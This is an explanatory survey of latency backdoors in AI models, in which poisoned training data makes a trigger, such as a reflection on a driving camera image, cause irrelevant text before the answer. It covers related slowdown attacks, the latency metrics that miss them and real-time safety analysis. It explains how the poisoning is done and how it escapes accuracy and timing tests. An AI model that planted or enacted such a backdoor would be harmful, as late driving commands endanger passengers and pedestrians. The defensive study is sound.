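# Backdoors that slow AI models down with long outputs, and why delay is a safety harm of its own

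## What a latency backdoor is and where the idea came from

A latency backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in an AI model during training so that the model answers slowly when a chosen signal appears in its input. The model usually still gives the right answer, but it writes a lot of unneeded text first, which delays the answer. Research on deliberately slowing neural networks dates from about 2020, and backdoors that slow a model by making it wordy are more recent.

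A driving model provides a concrete case. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, trained two models to answer questions about road scenes from the images of a car's six cameras. On ordinary images the models answered normally. When a faint reflection lay over the front-camera image, for instance the ghost of a bicycle on glass, they sometimes opened with an unrelated funny story, or with a notice that the software was out of date, and only then answered the question. The answer was mostly still right. Nobody had written a rule about reflections into the software. The researchers had added reflections to a tenth of the training images and put the irrelevant text in front of the matching answers, and the models had learned that the two go together. (The researchers counted extra words here, not extra seconds.)

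Both were vision-language models, which take images and text as input and generate text. The researchers planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, here the reflection. They did this by data poisoning, which means altering some of the examples from which a model learns. The share of altered examples is called the poisoning rate.

Longer outputs take longer to produce because a language model writes one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, give the word "athazagoraphobia", which a common English vocabulary splits into four tokens, or seven if one letter is mistyped. To produce each token, the model takes the input and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it. It repeats this until it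 generates a special end marker or reaches a length limit, so an output of N tokens needs about N rounds of computation, one after another. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, measured energy use and response time on vision-language models and found that both grew roughly linearly with output length. If a story comes before the answer, the model has to generate the whole story first.

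### Inputs that slow an unaltered model

Latency backdoors grew out of attacks that slow a model down without modifying it. Computer security distinguishes between a system's confidentiality, integrity, and availability, meaning timely and reliable access to it. Shumailov and colleagues observed that attacks on machine learning had targeted confidentiality and integrity but neglected availability. Their sponge examples are inputs designed to make a model use as much time and energy as possible. Such inputs exist because two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation. In a translation model, an unfamiliar string breaks into many tokens, and some strings also make the model write a very long translation.

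Shumailov and colleagues found such strings with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding. It starts from a pool of random texts, measures how much time or energy the model spends on each, keeps the tenth that use the most, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. The best results raised the response time and energy use of language models about 30-fold. Image models slowed far less. The search also worked on Microsoft's Azure translator, whose internals the researchers could not see. Inputs of 50 characters raised its response time from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds and produced translations thousands of characters long. Because a string bred from random text has no correct translation, there is hardly an answer for the attack to keep intact.

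*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepSloth, an attack that slows down early-exit (or "multi-exit") image classifiers. These networks have small extra classifiers at intermediate layers, and if one of them is confident enough, the network stops there and skips the remaining layers. This saves time on easy images, which helps on weak hardware. DeepSloth adds a perturbation too faint for a person to notice that pushes every intermediate classifier towards giving all labels equal probability. None of them is then confident enough to stop the network, so the image passes through every layer. Hong and colleagues scored the networks by how well they used their exits, from 0 for never stopping early to almost 1 for nearly always stopping at once, and DeepSloth cut that score by 90 to 100%. When the first layers ran on a device and the rest on a remote server, responses took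 1.5 to 5 times as long, because images that could have been finished on the device now had to be sent to the server.

They also tried attacks that other researchers had built to cause wrong answers, and these mostly failed to slow anything down. In one test, such an attack dropped a network's accuracy from 89% to 10%, but its early-exit score rose from 0.77 to 0.85 because the network was highly confident in its wrong answers, and confidence lets it stop early. An attacker who wants to slow a model down therefore has to design the attack for that purpose. In *SlowBERT*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues later adapted the early-exit attack to BERT, Google's text model, by making small changes to the input text instead of to pixels.

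An early-exit network never needs more computation than one full pass through its layers. Text generation can take far more, because the model can keep writing up to its length limit. Gao and colleagues exploited this with "verbose images", which are altered almost invisibly so that a vision-language model describing them fails to stop. The alteration mainly works by lowering the probability of the end marker at every position in the output. That alone is not enough, because each token depends on the ones before it and a sentence that unfolds as usual tends to end as usual. The alteration therefore also makes the choice of each token less certain and the whole text more varied. Across four models, outputs became 7.87 times longer on one set of photographs and 8.56 times longer on another. They also contained invented content, so the attack makes the answer less accurate as well as slower.

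Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) continue the work on crafted inputs in *LoopLLM*. They argue that suppressing the end marker gets harder as the output grows, so they steer the model into repeating itself instead. They append an optimised string to an otherwise ordinary question, and the model falls into a loop in which each repetition makes the next more likely. On one 13-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the average output rose from 298 tokens to 7,439.

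All of these attacks require the attacker to get a specially made input to the model while it is in use. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that finding such an input without access to the model's internals can take prohibitively long, partly because the model responds more slowly as the search succeeds.

### Slowness planted in training

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the slowdown into the model itself. Some chips save work by skipping the parts of a network that are inactive for a given input. Sponge poisoning trains the network to keep more parts active, which cancelled nearly all of the saving in their experiments. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) applies sponge attacks to networks that compute with brief pulses. It also describes SkipSponge, a variant that edits a trained model's weights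 (the numbers set by training) without retraining. Sponge poisoning has no trigger, so the model is slower on every input, and an owner who compares its running costs with those of a clean model has a fair chance of noticing.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks*, made the slowdown depend on a trigger. They worked on early-exit image classifiers and were, to their knowledge, the first to study a backdoor against efficiency. Their method, EfficFrog, first optimises a small visual pattern to serve as the trigger. It then trains the network so that every intermediate classifier gives the right label on clean images but spreads its confidence evenly on images with the pattern. The training for images with the pattern puts most weight on the earliest exits, because a network that stops at the first exit never reaches the later ones. DeepSloth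 uses the same mechanism, but EfficFrog builds it into the network's weights, and one pattern works on any image.

When the trigger was present, the backdoored networks used an average of 2.9 to 4.6 blocks of computation per image, depending on the network, dataset and poisoning rate. With two older backdoors, which aim to cause wrong labels, the average stayed near 1. On clean images, the backdoored networks were about as accurate as an unaltered network and used about as much computation. These figures count computation, and the time it takes depends on the hardware. The training goals also don't address whether the final label on a triggered image is right.

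The reflection attack on driving models combines the trigger from this work with the long outputs of verbose images. A language model learns to reproduce the answers in its training data, so an attacker can get long answers by writing them into that data, without an optimised pattern or a special training objective. Each altered example puts irrelevant text before the true answer, so the model learns to give both.

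### Backdoors that wait

The word "delayed" has a different sense in part of the backdoor literature. In March 2026 Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, presented a backdoor that ignores its trigger at first and starts to act only after it has met the trigger many times. They attached a small counting module to a text classifier. If O is the number of triggered inputs so far, the module computes

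T(O) = a / (O + 1)ᵇ,

which shrinks as O grows, and the backdoor wakes once T falls below a threshold c. By choosing a, b and c the attacker sets the moment of waking. In the experiments that moment came at about 500 triggered inputs. There were almost no successful attacks before then, apart from a few between 400 and 500, and afterwards the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label on 98.7 to 100% of triggered texts, depending on the dataset.

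Ding and colleagues call the waiting period the "latency phase", a term easily confused with the latency in a latency backdoor. They mean the time between planting the backdoor and the first harm, whereas in a latency backdoor it is the time between a question and its answer. Their classifier outputs a single label, so there is no text to lengthen, and the harm is a wrong label. They illustrate the danger with a financial chatbot that answers questions about a stock sensibly for months, then recommends a fraudulent purchase on the day the attacker has picked, though its reply need not be slow. *Mind Your Heart* (2022) describes another kind of waiting, in which the backdoor stays inactive until the victims themselves convert the model to early-exit form for deployment. An attacker could presumably give a latency backdoor a waiting period too, since when a backdoor activates and what it then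 does are separate choices.

### Who could plant one, and to what end

To plant a latency backdoor, an attacker has to tamper with the model or its training data before the victim uses the model. The reflection attack requires only that the victim train on altered pairs of images and answers, so in principle someone who controls part of a public dataset could carry it out without touching the model. But a tenth of a dataset is a lot for an outside contributor to alter. A contractor or cloud platform that fine-tunes a model for a client, training it further on the client's examples, could easily alter that much. Chen and colleagues assume this stronger kind of attacker, who controls the whole training process. Cinà and colleagues add another route, federated learning, in which many participants send changes to a shared model and a few malicious changes can be enough.

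A third way to plant the backdoor is through the checkpoint, the saved file of a trained model that people share and download. People who download one usually don't see the training data or the training run. In the attack Ding and colleagues describe, the attacker alters the file while someone packages or distributes it, which requires no access to the data on either side.

The trigger then has to appear in the input. In EfficFrog, the attacker deliberately adds the pattern to an image. But a reflection on glass can appear on any road, so a backdoor triggered by one could activate by chance, with no attacker nearby.

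Chen and colleagues write the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. Let θ be the weights the attacker is choosing, θ₀ the weights of the clean model, x a clean input and x ⊕ r the same input with the trigger r added. The attacker wants to

maximise the average of Cost(θ, x ⊕ r),

while keeping Accuracy(θ, x) ≈ Accuracy(θ₀, x) and Cost(θ, x) ≈ Cost(θ₀, x), with the trigger small enough to escape notice.

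For a model that generates text, the length of the output is in effect the measure of how much computation it uses. The two conditions on clean inputs hide the backdoor from ordinary testing, because a buyer who runs the model on a standard set of questions sees normal answers of normal length. In a latency backdoor of the reflection type, the answer at the end of the long output should also match the one the clean model would have given, a condition that Chen and colleagues do not impose. A test that grades only the answer can then miss the backdoor even if it includes the trigger, and a person who reads the output may take it for ordinary rambling. Some attackers instead poison a text model so that it writes until the length limit cuts it off and never gives an answer, which uses more of the victim's computing time but is much easier to spot.

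## How inference delay is measured

Inference latency is the wall-clock time from giving a model its input to receiving its output. For a model that generates text it is roughly

latency ≈ queueing time + input-processing time + N × time per token,

where N is the number of output tokens. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, divide a request in the same way, into scheduling, "prefill" (processing the input) and "decode" (generating the output). If the model runs on a remote server, the network adds some time as well. A latency backdoor works by raising N.

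A model can process thousands of input tokens in parallel because the whole input exists from the start. This stage, called prefill, produces the first output token. In the next stage, called decode, the model needs a separate pass for each further token. It keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, but the chip still has to read the cache and the model's weights from memory on each pass. The chip's calculating speed therefore limits prefill, while its memory speed limits decode.

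*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference between prefill and decode in Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short piece of reasoning and then plans a path. When six copies of an input were processed together instead of one, prefill took 5.28 times as long. Decode took only 1.32 times as long, because each reading of the weights served all six copies.

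*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the model, gives real timings for the formula. It lists 3.43 ms for encoding the camera images, 16.54 ms for prefill, 70 ms for 40 reasoning tokens and 8.75 ms for computing the path, or about 99 ms in total. Reasoning takes about 70% of that time even though it is only a sentence or two. A variant that also wrote the path as 127 tokens took 312 ms in total.

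### What changes each term

The time per token varies more than fiftyfold across three set-ups. The figures above give 1.75 ms per token. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured about 18 ms per token (56.4 tokens per second) for the later Alpamayo 1.5 on the same type of graphics card. Jeon and colleagues measured about 99 ms per token (10.12 tokens per second) on another NVIDIA machine, the DGX Spark. Differences in software, and perhaps in model size, presumably explain part of the gap. At these speeds, 200 extra tokens would add about 0.35, 3.5 and 20 seconds respectively.

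Caching shortens prefill, but it doesn't reduce the time a model takes to generate a long output. If many requests begin with the same text, a server can store the results for that text and process only the rest. A driving model can do something similar with video. Alpamayo 1.5 uses the last four frames from each camera, three of which it already processed at the previous step. By reusing those results, Li and colleagues made image encoding and prefill more than three times faster.

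Speculative decoding speeds up the output by having a small draft model guess several tokens ahead. The large model then checks the guesses in one pass and keeps those that pass. In *FlashDrive* this helped cut decoding from 271.7 to 58.2 ms, because reasoning about traffic is formulaic and easy to guess. Gaikwad (2026) notes in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, an Internet-Draft still in progress, that large models accept fewer guesses in creative writing than in code and structured text. A poisoned driving model that opens with a funny story would probably lose some of the speed-up, so each irrelevant token would take longer than a normal one. Because the formula uses a single time per token, it would then underestimate the delay.

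Other users' requests mostly affect queueing time, which is close to zero on a quiet server and can exceed the rest of the delay on a busy one. One very long answer does not hold up everyone behind it, because modern servers use continuous batching, generating tokens for many requests side by side and admitting a new request as soon as any other finishes. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) filled 50 to 75% of a server's traffic with LoopLLM, the attack that traps a model in repetition. Normal users waited only about 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token and about 7% longer for each later one, so the attack mainly delayed the long requests themselves.

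*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. In its simulated service, 5 to 10 malicious prompts a minute cut the server's output to about 1% of its capacity and increased the wait for a first token up to 100-fold. The results probably differ because of memory. Every token a model writes adds to the key-value cache, and once the caches fill the chip's memory, new requests have to wait. Wang and colleagues' result assumes spare memory, whereas the *ThinkTrap* server eventually ran out and some processes crashed. A car or robot with its own computer may have no other users, so the delay that matters for a latency backdoor there is that of the triggered request itself.

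### Standard metrics and what they miss

Engineers who run language models as a service have their own vocabulary for delay. Time to first token is the time from the request to the first generated token, so it covers queueing and prefill. Time per output token is the average time for each token after the first. End-to-end latency runs from the request to the last token. NVIDIA's *Metrics*, part of the documentation for its benchmarking tool, relates them as follows:

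time per output token = (end-to-end latency − time to first token) / (N − 1).

The calculation subtracts one from the output token count because prefill has already produced the first token. Tools differ in such details, and NVIDIA warns against comparing results unless the definitions match.

Suppose a model needs 0.3 seconds to process its input and 20 ms per output token, with no queue. A 40-token answer takes 0.3 + 40 × 0.02 = 1.1 seconds. If the model first writes 200 irrelevant tokens, the same answer takes 0.3 + 240 × 0.02 = 5.1 seconds. (With N − 1 in place of N, both totals are 0.02 seconds lower.)

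| | Answer only | 200 irrelevant tokens, then the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 40 | 240 |
| Time to first token | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Time per output token | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| End-to-end latency per token | 27.5 ms | about 21 ms |
| First token of the real answer | 0.3 s | 4.3 s |
| End-to-end latency | 1.1 s | 5.1 s |

Time to first token is the same in both cases, because the first irrelevant token arrives as promptly as the first token of a real answer would. Time per output token is also the same. According to *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026), MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark suite, rates a system by how much work it can handle while these two metrics stay within set limits, and it also checks the output text against reference answers. On timing alone, though, the poisoned model in the example would do as well as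 the clean one.

End-to-end latency divided by the number of tokens, often called normalised latency, is misleading here. Under the attack it falls from 27.5 to about 21 ms per token, which makes the model look faster. Agrawal and colleagues had already criticised this metric because it spreads a fixed wait over however many tokens follow.

Streaming, in which the server sends each token as soon as the model generates it, does not prevent the delay when the answer comes last, and it makes the relative slowdown larger. Suppose a system can act on the first token of the answer, as it might if the answer begins with "brake". With streaming, it could act after 0.3 seconds with the clean model and 4.3 seconds with the poisoned one, about 14 times as long. If it waits for the full text, the time rises from 1.1 to 5.1 seconds, less than 5 times as long. Without streaming, all tokens arrive together,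 so the time to first token measured from outside equals the end-to-end latency and includes the delay the attack adds.

The relevant measure of delay is the time to usable answer, which runs from the request to the part of the output the system can act on. Some serving benchmarks use a similar measure, "time to first visible token", for reasoning models, which think in hidden text before they reply. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) defines it as the time until the user sees a token, and *Token Arena* (2026) puts the gap between the first token and the first visible one at tens of seconds. This measure would expose a backdoor that lengthens the hidden thinking, but it would miss one that adds an irrelevant prefix to the answer, because the prefix is itself visible. To time the usable answer, somebody has to decide where in the output it begins, which a standard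 tool cannot determine.

The usable output of a driving model like Alpamayo is the planned path. The model computes this path only after it finishes reasoning, so every extra reasoning token delays it.

Operators also look at how latency is distributed over many requests. P50 is the median, and P99 is the value that 99% of requests stay below. *InferenceBench* (2026) reports its latency metrics at P50, P90 and P99. High percentiles can reveal slow requests that the median hides, but only if those requests are common enough. If the trigger appears in one request in 200 and always works, the median and P99 both look normal, and the mean rises by just 0.02 seconds in the example above. P99.9 would reveal the delay, but Gaikwad says a reliable P99.9 needs at least 10,000 requests, compared with 1,000 for P99. *Token Arena* bases its P99 on 50 probes per region, so that value is little more than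 the latency of the slowest probe. Measuring a backdoor's effect therefore requires testing triggered inputs separately.

### Words, tokens, ratios, seconds and joules

Studies of these attacks often measure something other than time. The easiest measure is a word count, which Liu and colleagues used in their driving study with reflections. But a prefix full of numbers, code or misspellings contains more tokens per word than plain English, so a word count can understate its length in tokens.

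The number of output tokens is the best measure of what the backdoor does to the model, because tokens correspond to the steps of generation and the count does not depend on how busy the machine was. It is a poor measure of the effect on the user, since the same 200 tokens could take 0.35 seconds or 20. Different models also split the same text into tokens differently, which is why *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a companion draft, requires testers to name the tokeniser. When an output reaches the cap, or length limit, nobody knows how long it would have become, and an average over many such outputs mostly reflects the cap. *ThinkTrap*, for example, used output length as a measure of success with a cap of 4,096 tokens.

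Relative length, such as "six times as long", omits the length of the original answer, so it doesn't show how much time was added. At 20 ms per token, making a 4-token answer ten times as long adds 0.72 seconds, while doubling a 1,000-token answer adds 20 seconds. The ratio also overstates the slowdown, because a longer output leaves queueing and prefill time unchanged. In the worked example, the output becomes 6 times as long, but latency increases only 4.6 times. Length and latency also did not rise in proportion in SlowBA, an attack on a screen-operating agent.

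*BadThink* (2025), which presents a backdoor that makes a reasoning model think at excessive length, instead counts the triggered runs whose reasoning is more than twice the median length of clean runs. In its tests, 94% of triggered runs exceeded this threshold. This measure shows how reliably a trigger works, but a run just over the threshold counts the same as one of more than 10,000 tokens, which the backdoor often produced.

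Seconds are the only measure that can be compared directly with a deadline, but they are also the hardest to compare across systems because they depend on the chip, the software and the load during the test. The time also depends on which parts of the system are included. Gaikwad distinguishes the bare model, a service with safety filters and login checks, and a complete system that calls tools, and advises against comparing figures across them without adjustment. A figure for the bare model may be a fair estimate of the delay the backdoor adds but underestimate the total time until a car brakes.

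Energy, measured in joules, matters for a battery-powered robot or an electricity bill. The survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) names two energy counterparts to the usual latency metrics, energy per request and energy to first token. Energy per request would register an irrelevant prefix, but energy to first token would miss it, just as time to first token does. Energy can also rise without any added wait, for instance if a chip activates more of its circuits in parallel, and a request can wait in a queue for seconds while using hardly any energy of its own.

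### The average delay and the delay when the backdoor fires

A backdoor does not always work when its trigger is present. The share of triggered inputs on which it does is the attack success rate, written p here. The average latency over all triggered inputs is then

average = p × (latency when the backdoor fires) + (1 − p) × (latency when it does not).

If triggered inputs on which the backdoor stays inactive take as long as usual, this simplifies to

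extra delay when it fires = average extra delay / p.

For a system with a deadline, the backdoor's success rate and the delay when it fires are both more informative than the average over triggered inputs. For example, if the backdoor fires on a quarter of triggered inputs, the model that needs 1.1 seconds normally and 5.1 seconds with the prefix averages 2.1 seconds on those inputs, one second more than normal. If the system needs its answer within 3 seconds, the average meets the deadline, but a quarter of the answers take 5.1 seconds and miss it.

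An average delay can hide slow frames even without an attack. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied SimLingo, a driving model that took 1,396.6 ms per frame and wrote text for each one before choosing its action. Adding a small component that decides whether each frame needs the text, and usually skips it, cut the average to 549.5 ms. That average combines many fast frames with a few on which the model still writes, and those presumably take about as long as before.

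Dividing the average delay by p, the fraction of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fires, is only safe if both are measured on the same inputs with the same definition of firing. If researchers count the backdoor as firing only when a particular story appears, but other triggered outputs also become longer, the division attributes all of the extra time to the outputs with the story and overstates their delay. If they define firing by length, as in *BadThink*, every success is long by definition. It is safer to time the outputs where the backdoor fires separately from those where it doesn't, and to report both results.

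### What a sound measurement reports

The basic design needs four sets of runs: clean and triggered inputs, each on a clean model and on a poisoned one. The clean model with triggered inputs is easy to leave out, but it shows whether the trigger lengthens answers by itself. A reflected bicycle, for example, gives any model one more object to describe. The poisoned model with clean inputs shows whether the poisoning has made the model wordier in general. The delay that belongs to the backdoor is

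(poisoned model, triggered − poisoned model, clean) − (clean model, triggered − clean model, clean).

Suppose the poisoned model takes 5.1 seconds on triggered inputs and 1.2 seconds on clean ones, while the clean model takes 1.3 and 1.1 seconds. The trigger adds 3.9 seconds to the poisoned model's time and 0.2 seconds to the clean model's, so the backdoor accounts for 3.9 − 0.2 = 3.7 seconds.

To make such a figure interpretable, a study should also report the following, much of which Gaikwad's methodology draft requires of any benchmark:

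- The hardware, the model version, the numerical precision of the weights and the serving software, with any caching or speculative decoding, and whether other requests were running at the same time.
- The decoding settings, which govern how the model picks each token. If it picks at random among likely tokens, the length of the answer varies from run to run. If it always picks the likeliest, repeated runs normally give the same text and reveal only the variation in timing.
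- The output cap and how many outputs reached it. Alpamayo 1 has a default cap of 256 tokens, but Jeon and colleagues never saw it write more than 20. At their speed, 20 tokens take 2 seconds and 256 take 25. They kept the default because a tighter cap might harm the model's reasoning, so a backdoor in that set-up would have had 236 tokens to spare.
- When the clock starts and stops, and which part of the output counts as the usable answer.
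- The warm-up. The first requests after a start are often slow, and Gaikwad's draft requires at least 100 requests or 10,000 output tokens, whichever is more, before measurement begins.
- The number of different inputs, the number of runs on each, and the spread as well as the average. Jeon and colleagues averaged 100 runs for each timing, but on a single randomly chosen scene. That evens out the noise of the machine and leaves open how much the time varies from one scene to another.

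## Why a late answer is a different failure from a wrong one

Whether a delay of a few seconds does harm depends on when somebody needs the answer. Engineers who write software for aircraft controls and antilock brakes have long worked on this problem, which they call real-time computing. Stankovic and Ramamritham (1990) define a real-time system as one whose correctness depends on both its results and when it produces them. By this definition, a driving model that outputs "brake" after the car has reached the obstacle has failed, even though a grader would mark the answer correct.

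A real-time system must meet its deadlines, and finishing all the work sooner does not guarantee that. Lee, in a position paper on computers that control physical processes, recalls that Stankovic complained in 1988 of the misconception that real-time computing "is equivalent to fast computing". Shin and Ramanathan (1994), in *Real-Time Computing*, describe six tasks on two processors. One task must finish by time 16 and another by time 31. One schedule completes all the work by time 26 but misses the first deadline. Another takes until 31 and meets both. The first schedule is probably better for ordinary computing, but a real-time system can only use the second.

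Shin and Ramanathan classify deadlines by what happens when a system misses them. A deadline is hard if missing it can be catastrophic. An antilock braking program, for instance, reads the pedal pressure and the speed of each wheel, works out whether a wheel has locked, and moves the brake valves. If it acts too late, the car may spin. A deadline is firm if a late result is useless but the consequences are not severe, as with some database transactions. A deadline is soft if the result loses value gradually after the deadline.

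Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Real-Time Systems* uses "hard" in another sense, for systems in which a late result is worse than none because it tied up resources that other work could have used. A latency backdoor can have the same effect, since a model may not be processing newer camera images while it writes an irrelevant prefix. In the previous section's example, a normal answer took 1.1 seconds and a poisoned one 5.1, so a clean model could have finished four answers in the time the poisoned model needed for one.

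The application determines a system's deadline, which in turn determines the deadlines for its parts. Shin and Ramanathan describe an air-defence system that must destroy a missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. The system must identify the missile within 0.2 seconds, engage an interceptor within 5 seconds of detection and launch it within another 0.5 seconds. A language model in a car likewise gets only part of the available time, because the cameras, other software and brakes also need time.

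To guarantee that a system will meet its deadlines, designers need to know how long each task can take. They usually assume a worst case based on simulations and tests, and on rare occasions the real time may exceed it. A latency backdoor lets an attacker choose when that happens. If nobody tests the model with the trigger present, the assumed worst case comes from answers of normal length. Planning for the longest output the software allows would be safer, but it can be impractical. For Alpamayo 1 on the slower machine described earlier, designers would have to allow 25 seconds for reasoning that took about 2 seconds at most.

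Some scheduling methods divide a task into a mandatory part, which has to meet the deadline, and an optional part, which can miss it. An irrelevant prefix reverses this priority, because the model has to generate the worthless text before it can start the answer.

### Content failures and timing failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms for the ways computer systems fail. A system delivers a service to its users, who may be people or other machines, and it fails when that service deviates from correct service. In a content failure, the information is wrong. In a timing failure, it arrives too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. If both content and timing are wrong, the service has either halted, with complete silence as a special case, or become erratic, for instance by babbling.

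Whether a latency backdoor makes an answer late, wrong or both depends on who or what uses the output. Suppose a car's controller ignores all text until it finds a driving command. If the model writes a funny story before "brake", the controller only gets the command late, but a passenger reading the text on a screen also sees wrong content. If the output hits its length limit before the answer begins, the controller gets no command at all.

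A late answer can be a failure even if nobody has written down a deadline. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the system's purpose, so if a service meets its written specification but is still unacceptable, they fault the specification. A driving model's specification would have this defect if it set an accuracy target but no time limit.

They also separate a failure from its causes. A fault is the underlying cause, and an error is the incorrect internal state it produces. A latency backdoor fits their class of malicious logic faults, which includes Trojan horses and logic bombs. Such a fault can lie dormant until a particular input, the "activation pattern", activates it. In a latency backdoor, the trigger is that input and the unneeded text is the error. Whether the error causes the whole system to fail depends partly on redundancy. If a separate braking system acts in time, the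 car still stops and the model's delay remains an internal problem.

A latency backdoor normally delays a model's answer without any warning signal. A monitor that only checks whether the model is running would miss the problem, because tokens keep arriving at their usual rate. Engineers sometimes design components to fail only by stopping their output, which makes the failure easier for the rest of the system to recognise, but a model that writes four seconds of irrelevant text is still producing output.

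Backdoors can cause content failures in driving models too. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving via Graffiti and Cross-Lingual Triggers*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted one in DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about road scenes. The model produced the attacker's text when the images showed certain graffiti and the question was in another language, such as Chinese instead of English. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack worked on every triggered input for both sizes of the model. All the reported success rates are multiples of 5%, however, which suggests only about 20 triggered test cases. On clean inputs, the smaller model's score for matching the words of reference answers rose from 62.03 to 65.48, although two other measures fell slightly.

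An accuracy test on clean inputs can therefore miss this backdoor too. But once testers include the trigger, it shows up in the graded answers, unlike a latency backdoor.

### A command given too late

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding out how a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone has built it. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, describe a system as a set of controllers that send commands to a physical process and receive feedback from it. For each command, an analyst considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

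- The controller does not give the command.
- The controller gives the command in a situation where it is unsafe.
- The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas say these categories are provably complete. In their analysis, a late command is in a separate category from a wrong command or a missing one.

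Their main example is the automatic brake unit of an aircraft. One unsafe action is braking too late after touchdown, which a processing delay inside the unit could cause. The matching requirement is that the unit must brake within a number of seconds that they leave for the engineers to fill in. For a driving model, the unsafe action might be "the model commands braking more than X seconds after a pedestrian steps into the lane, while the car is moving". The car must be moving because the same delay in a parked car creates no hazard. If the model only describes the scene and other software chooses the action, its late output counts as delayed feedback, which the analyst considers in a later step.

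A command can come late even when no component breaks. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, the wheel brakes did not engage for 4 seconds, although the software worked exactly as designed (Thomas, 2018). To cover attacks, Leveson and Thomas also ask whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw. Analysts who ask this about a model's training data would have reason to consider a latency backdoor.

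However, STPA does not support the claim that late commands are worse than wrong ones. It is a worst-case method that identifies unsafe commands without estimating how likely they are to cause an accident. Leveson and Thomas keep a late command on the list of unsafe commands even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail.

### How late is too late

To fill in the missing number of seconds, car engineers can use the fault-tolerant time interval. The concept comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. As *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains, the interval is the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event, and the car's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within it. Texas Instruments describes the same sequence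 in a safety manual for its chips, where detection comes first and a safe state follows. In short,

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval.

A system detects a late answer by noticing that no answer has come, so the time it waits before giving up counts as detection time.

*FTTI* (2024), a blog post on the fault-tolerant time interval, gives 500 milliseconds as an example for unintended acceleration. A 4-second delay is eight times as long. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because a late answer is a different fault and each hazard has its own interval.

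Choosing the interval also involves judgement. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) criticises ISO 26262 for giving very little guidance on how to do it. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but they currently decide subjectively when the hazardous event begins. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021), which deals with commercial trucks, notes that this subjectivity often prevents agreement and uses simple calculations of motion instead.

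A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second, so if an answer arrives 4 seconds late, the car has gone about 56 metres further. At this speed, the delays given earlier for 200 extra tokens, of 0.35, 3.5 and 20 seconds, correspond to about 5, 49 and 278 metres.

For a stationary obstacle, the deadline follows from the distance d, the car's speed v and the rate a at which the brakes slow it:

deadline = d/v − v/(2a).

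The first term is the time the car needs to reach the obstacle at constant speed. The second allows for the braking distance. With an obstacle 40 metres ahead, a speed of 50 km/h and firm braking of 7 m/s², braking must start within 1.9 seconds. The model in the worked example normally answers at 1.1 seconds, which meets this deadline. With the irrelevant prefix, it answers at 5.1 seconds, but the car hits the obstacle at 2.9 seconds, still travelling at 50 km/h. Even if braking started only half a second after the deadline, the car would hit the obstacle at about 36 km/h.

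At 20 km/h the deadline is 6.8 seconds, so the same poisoned answer arrives in time. (These figures ignore the time the brakes take to engage and assume that nothing else in the car reacts to the obstacle.)

A late answer can also go out of date. Stankovic, Son and Hansson (1999) make a related point about databases. If a program uses temperature and pressure to control a chemical process, the two readings must come from nearly the same moment or the calculation will probably make no sense. A driving model that answers after 5.1 seconds describes a scene about 71 metres behind the car. Its answer that the left lane is free may have been true of the images but false by the time the car changes lane. If the controller acts on that answer anyway, the delay has caused the car to act on false information.

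### The argument that delay is worse than error

A wrong answer that arrives early can leave time to correct it. Suppose the model in the obstacle example wrongly reports a clear road after 1.1 seconds. The car still has 0.8 seconds before it has to brake, and in that time a radar system might contradict the report or an attentive driver might overrule it. A correct answer at 5.1 seconds leaves no such chance, because the wait has used up the time for checking and for a fallback.

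A fast model may also replace a wrong answer with a right one about a second later, but only if the cause of the mistake has gone. A reflection on the windscreen could remain for many seconds and repeatedly trigger a backdoor, whether the backdoor makes answers wrong or late.

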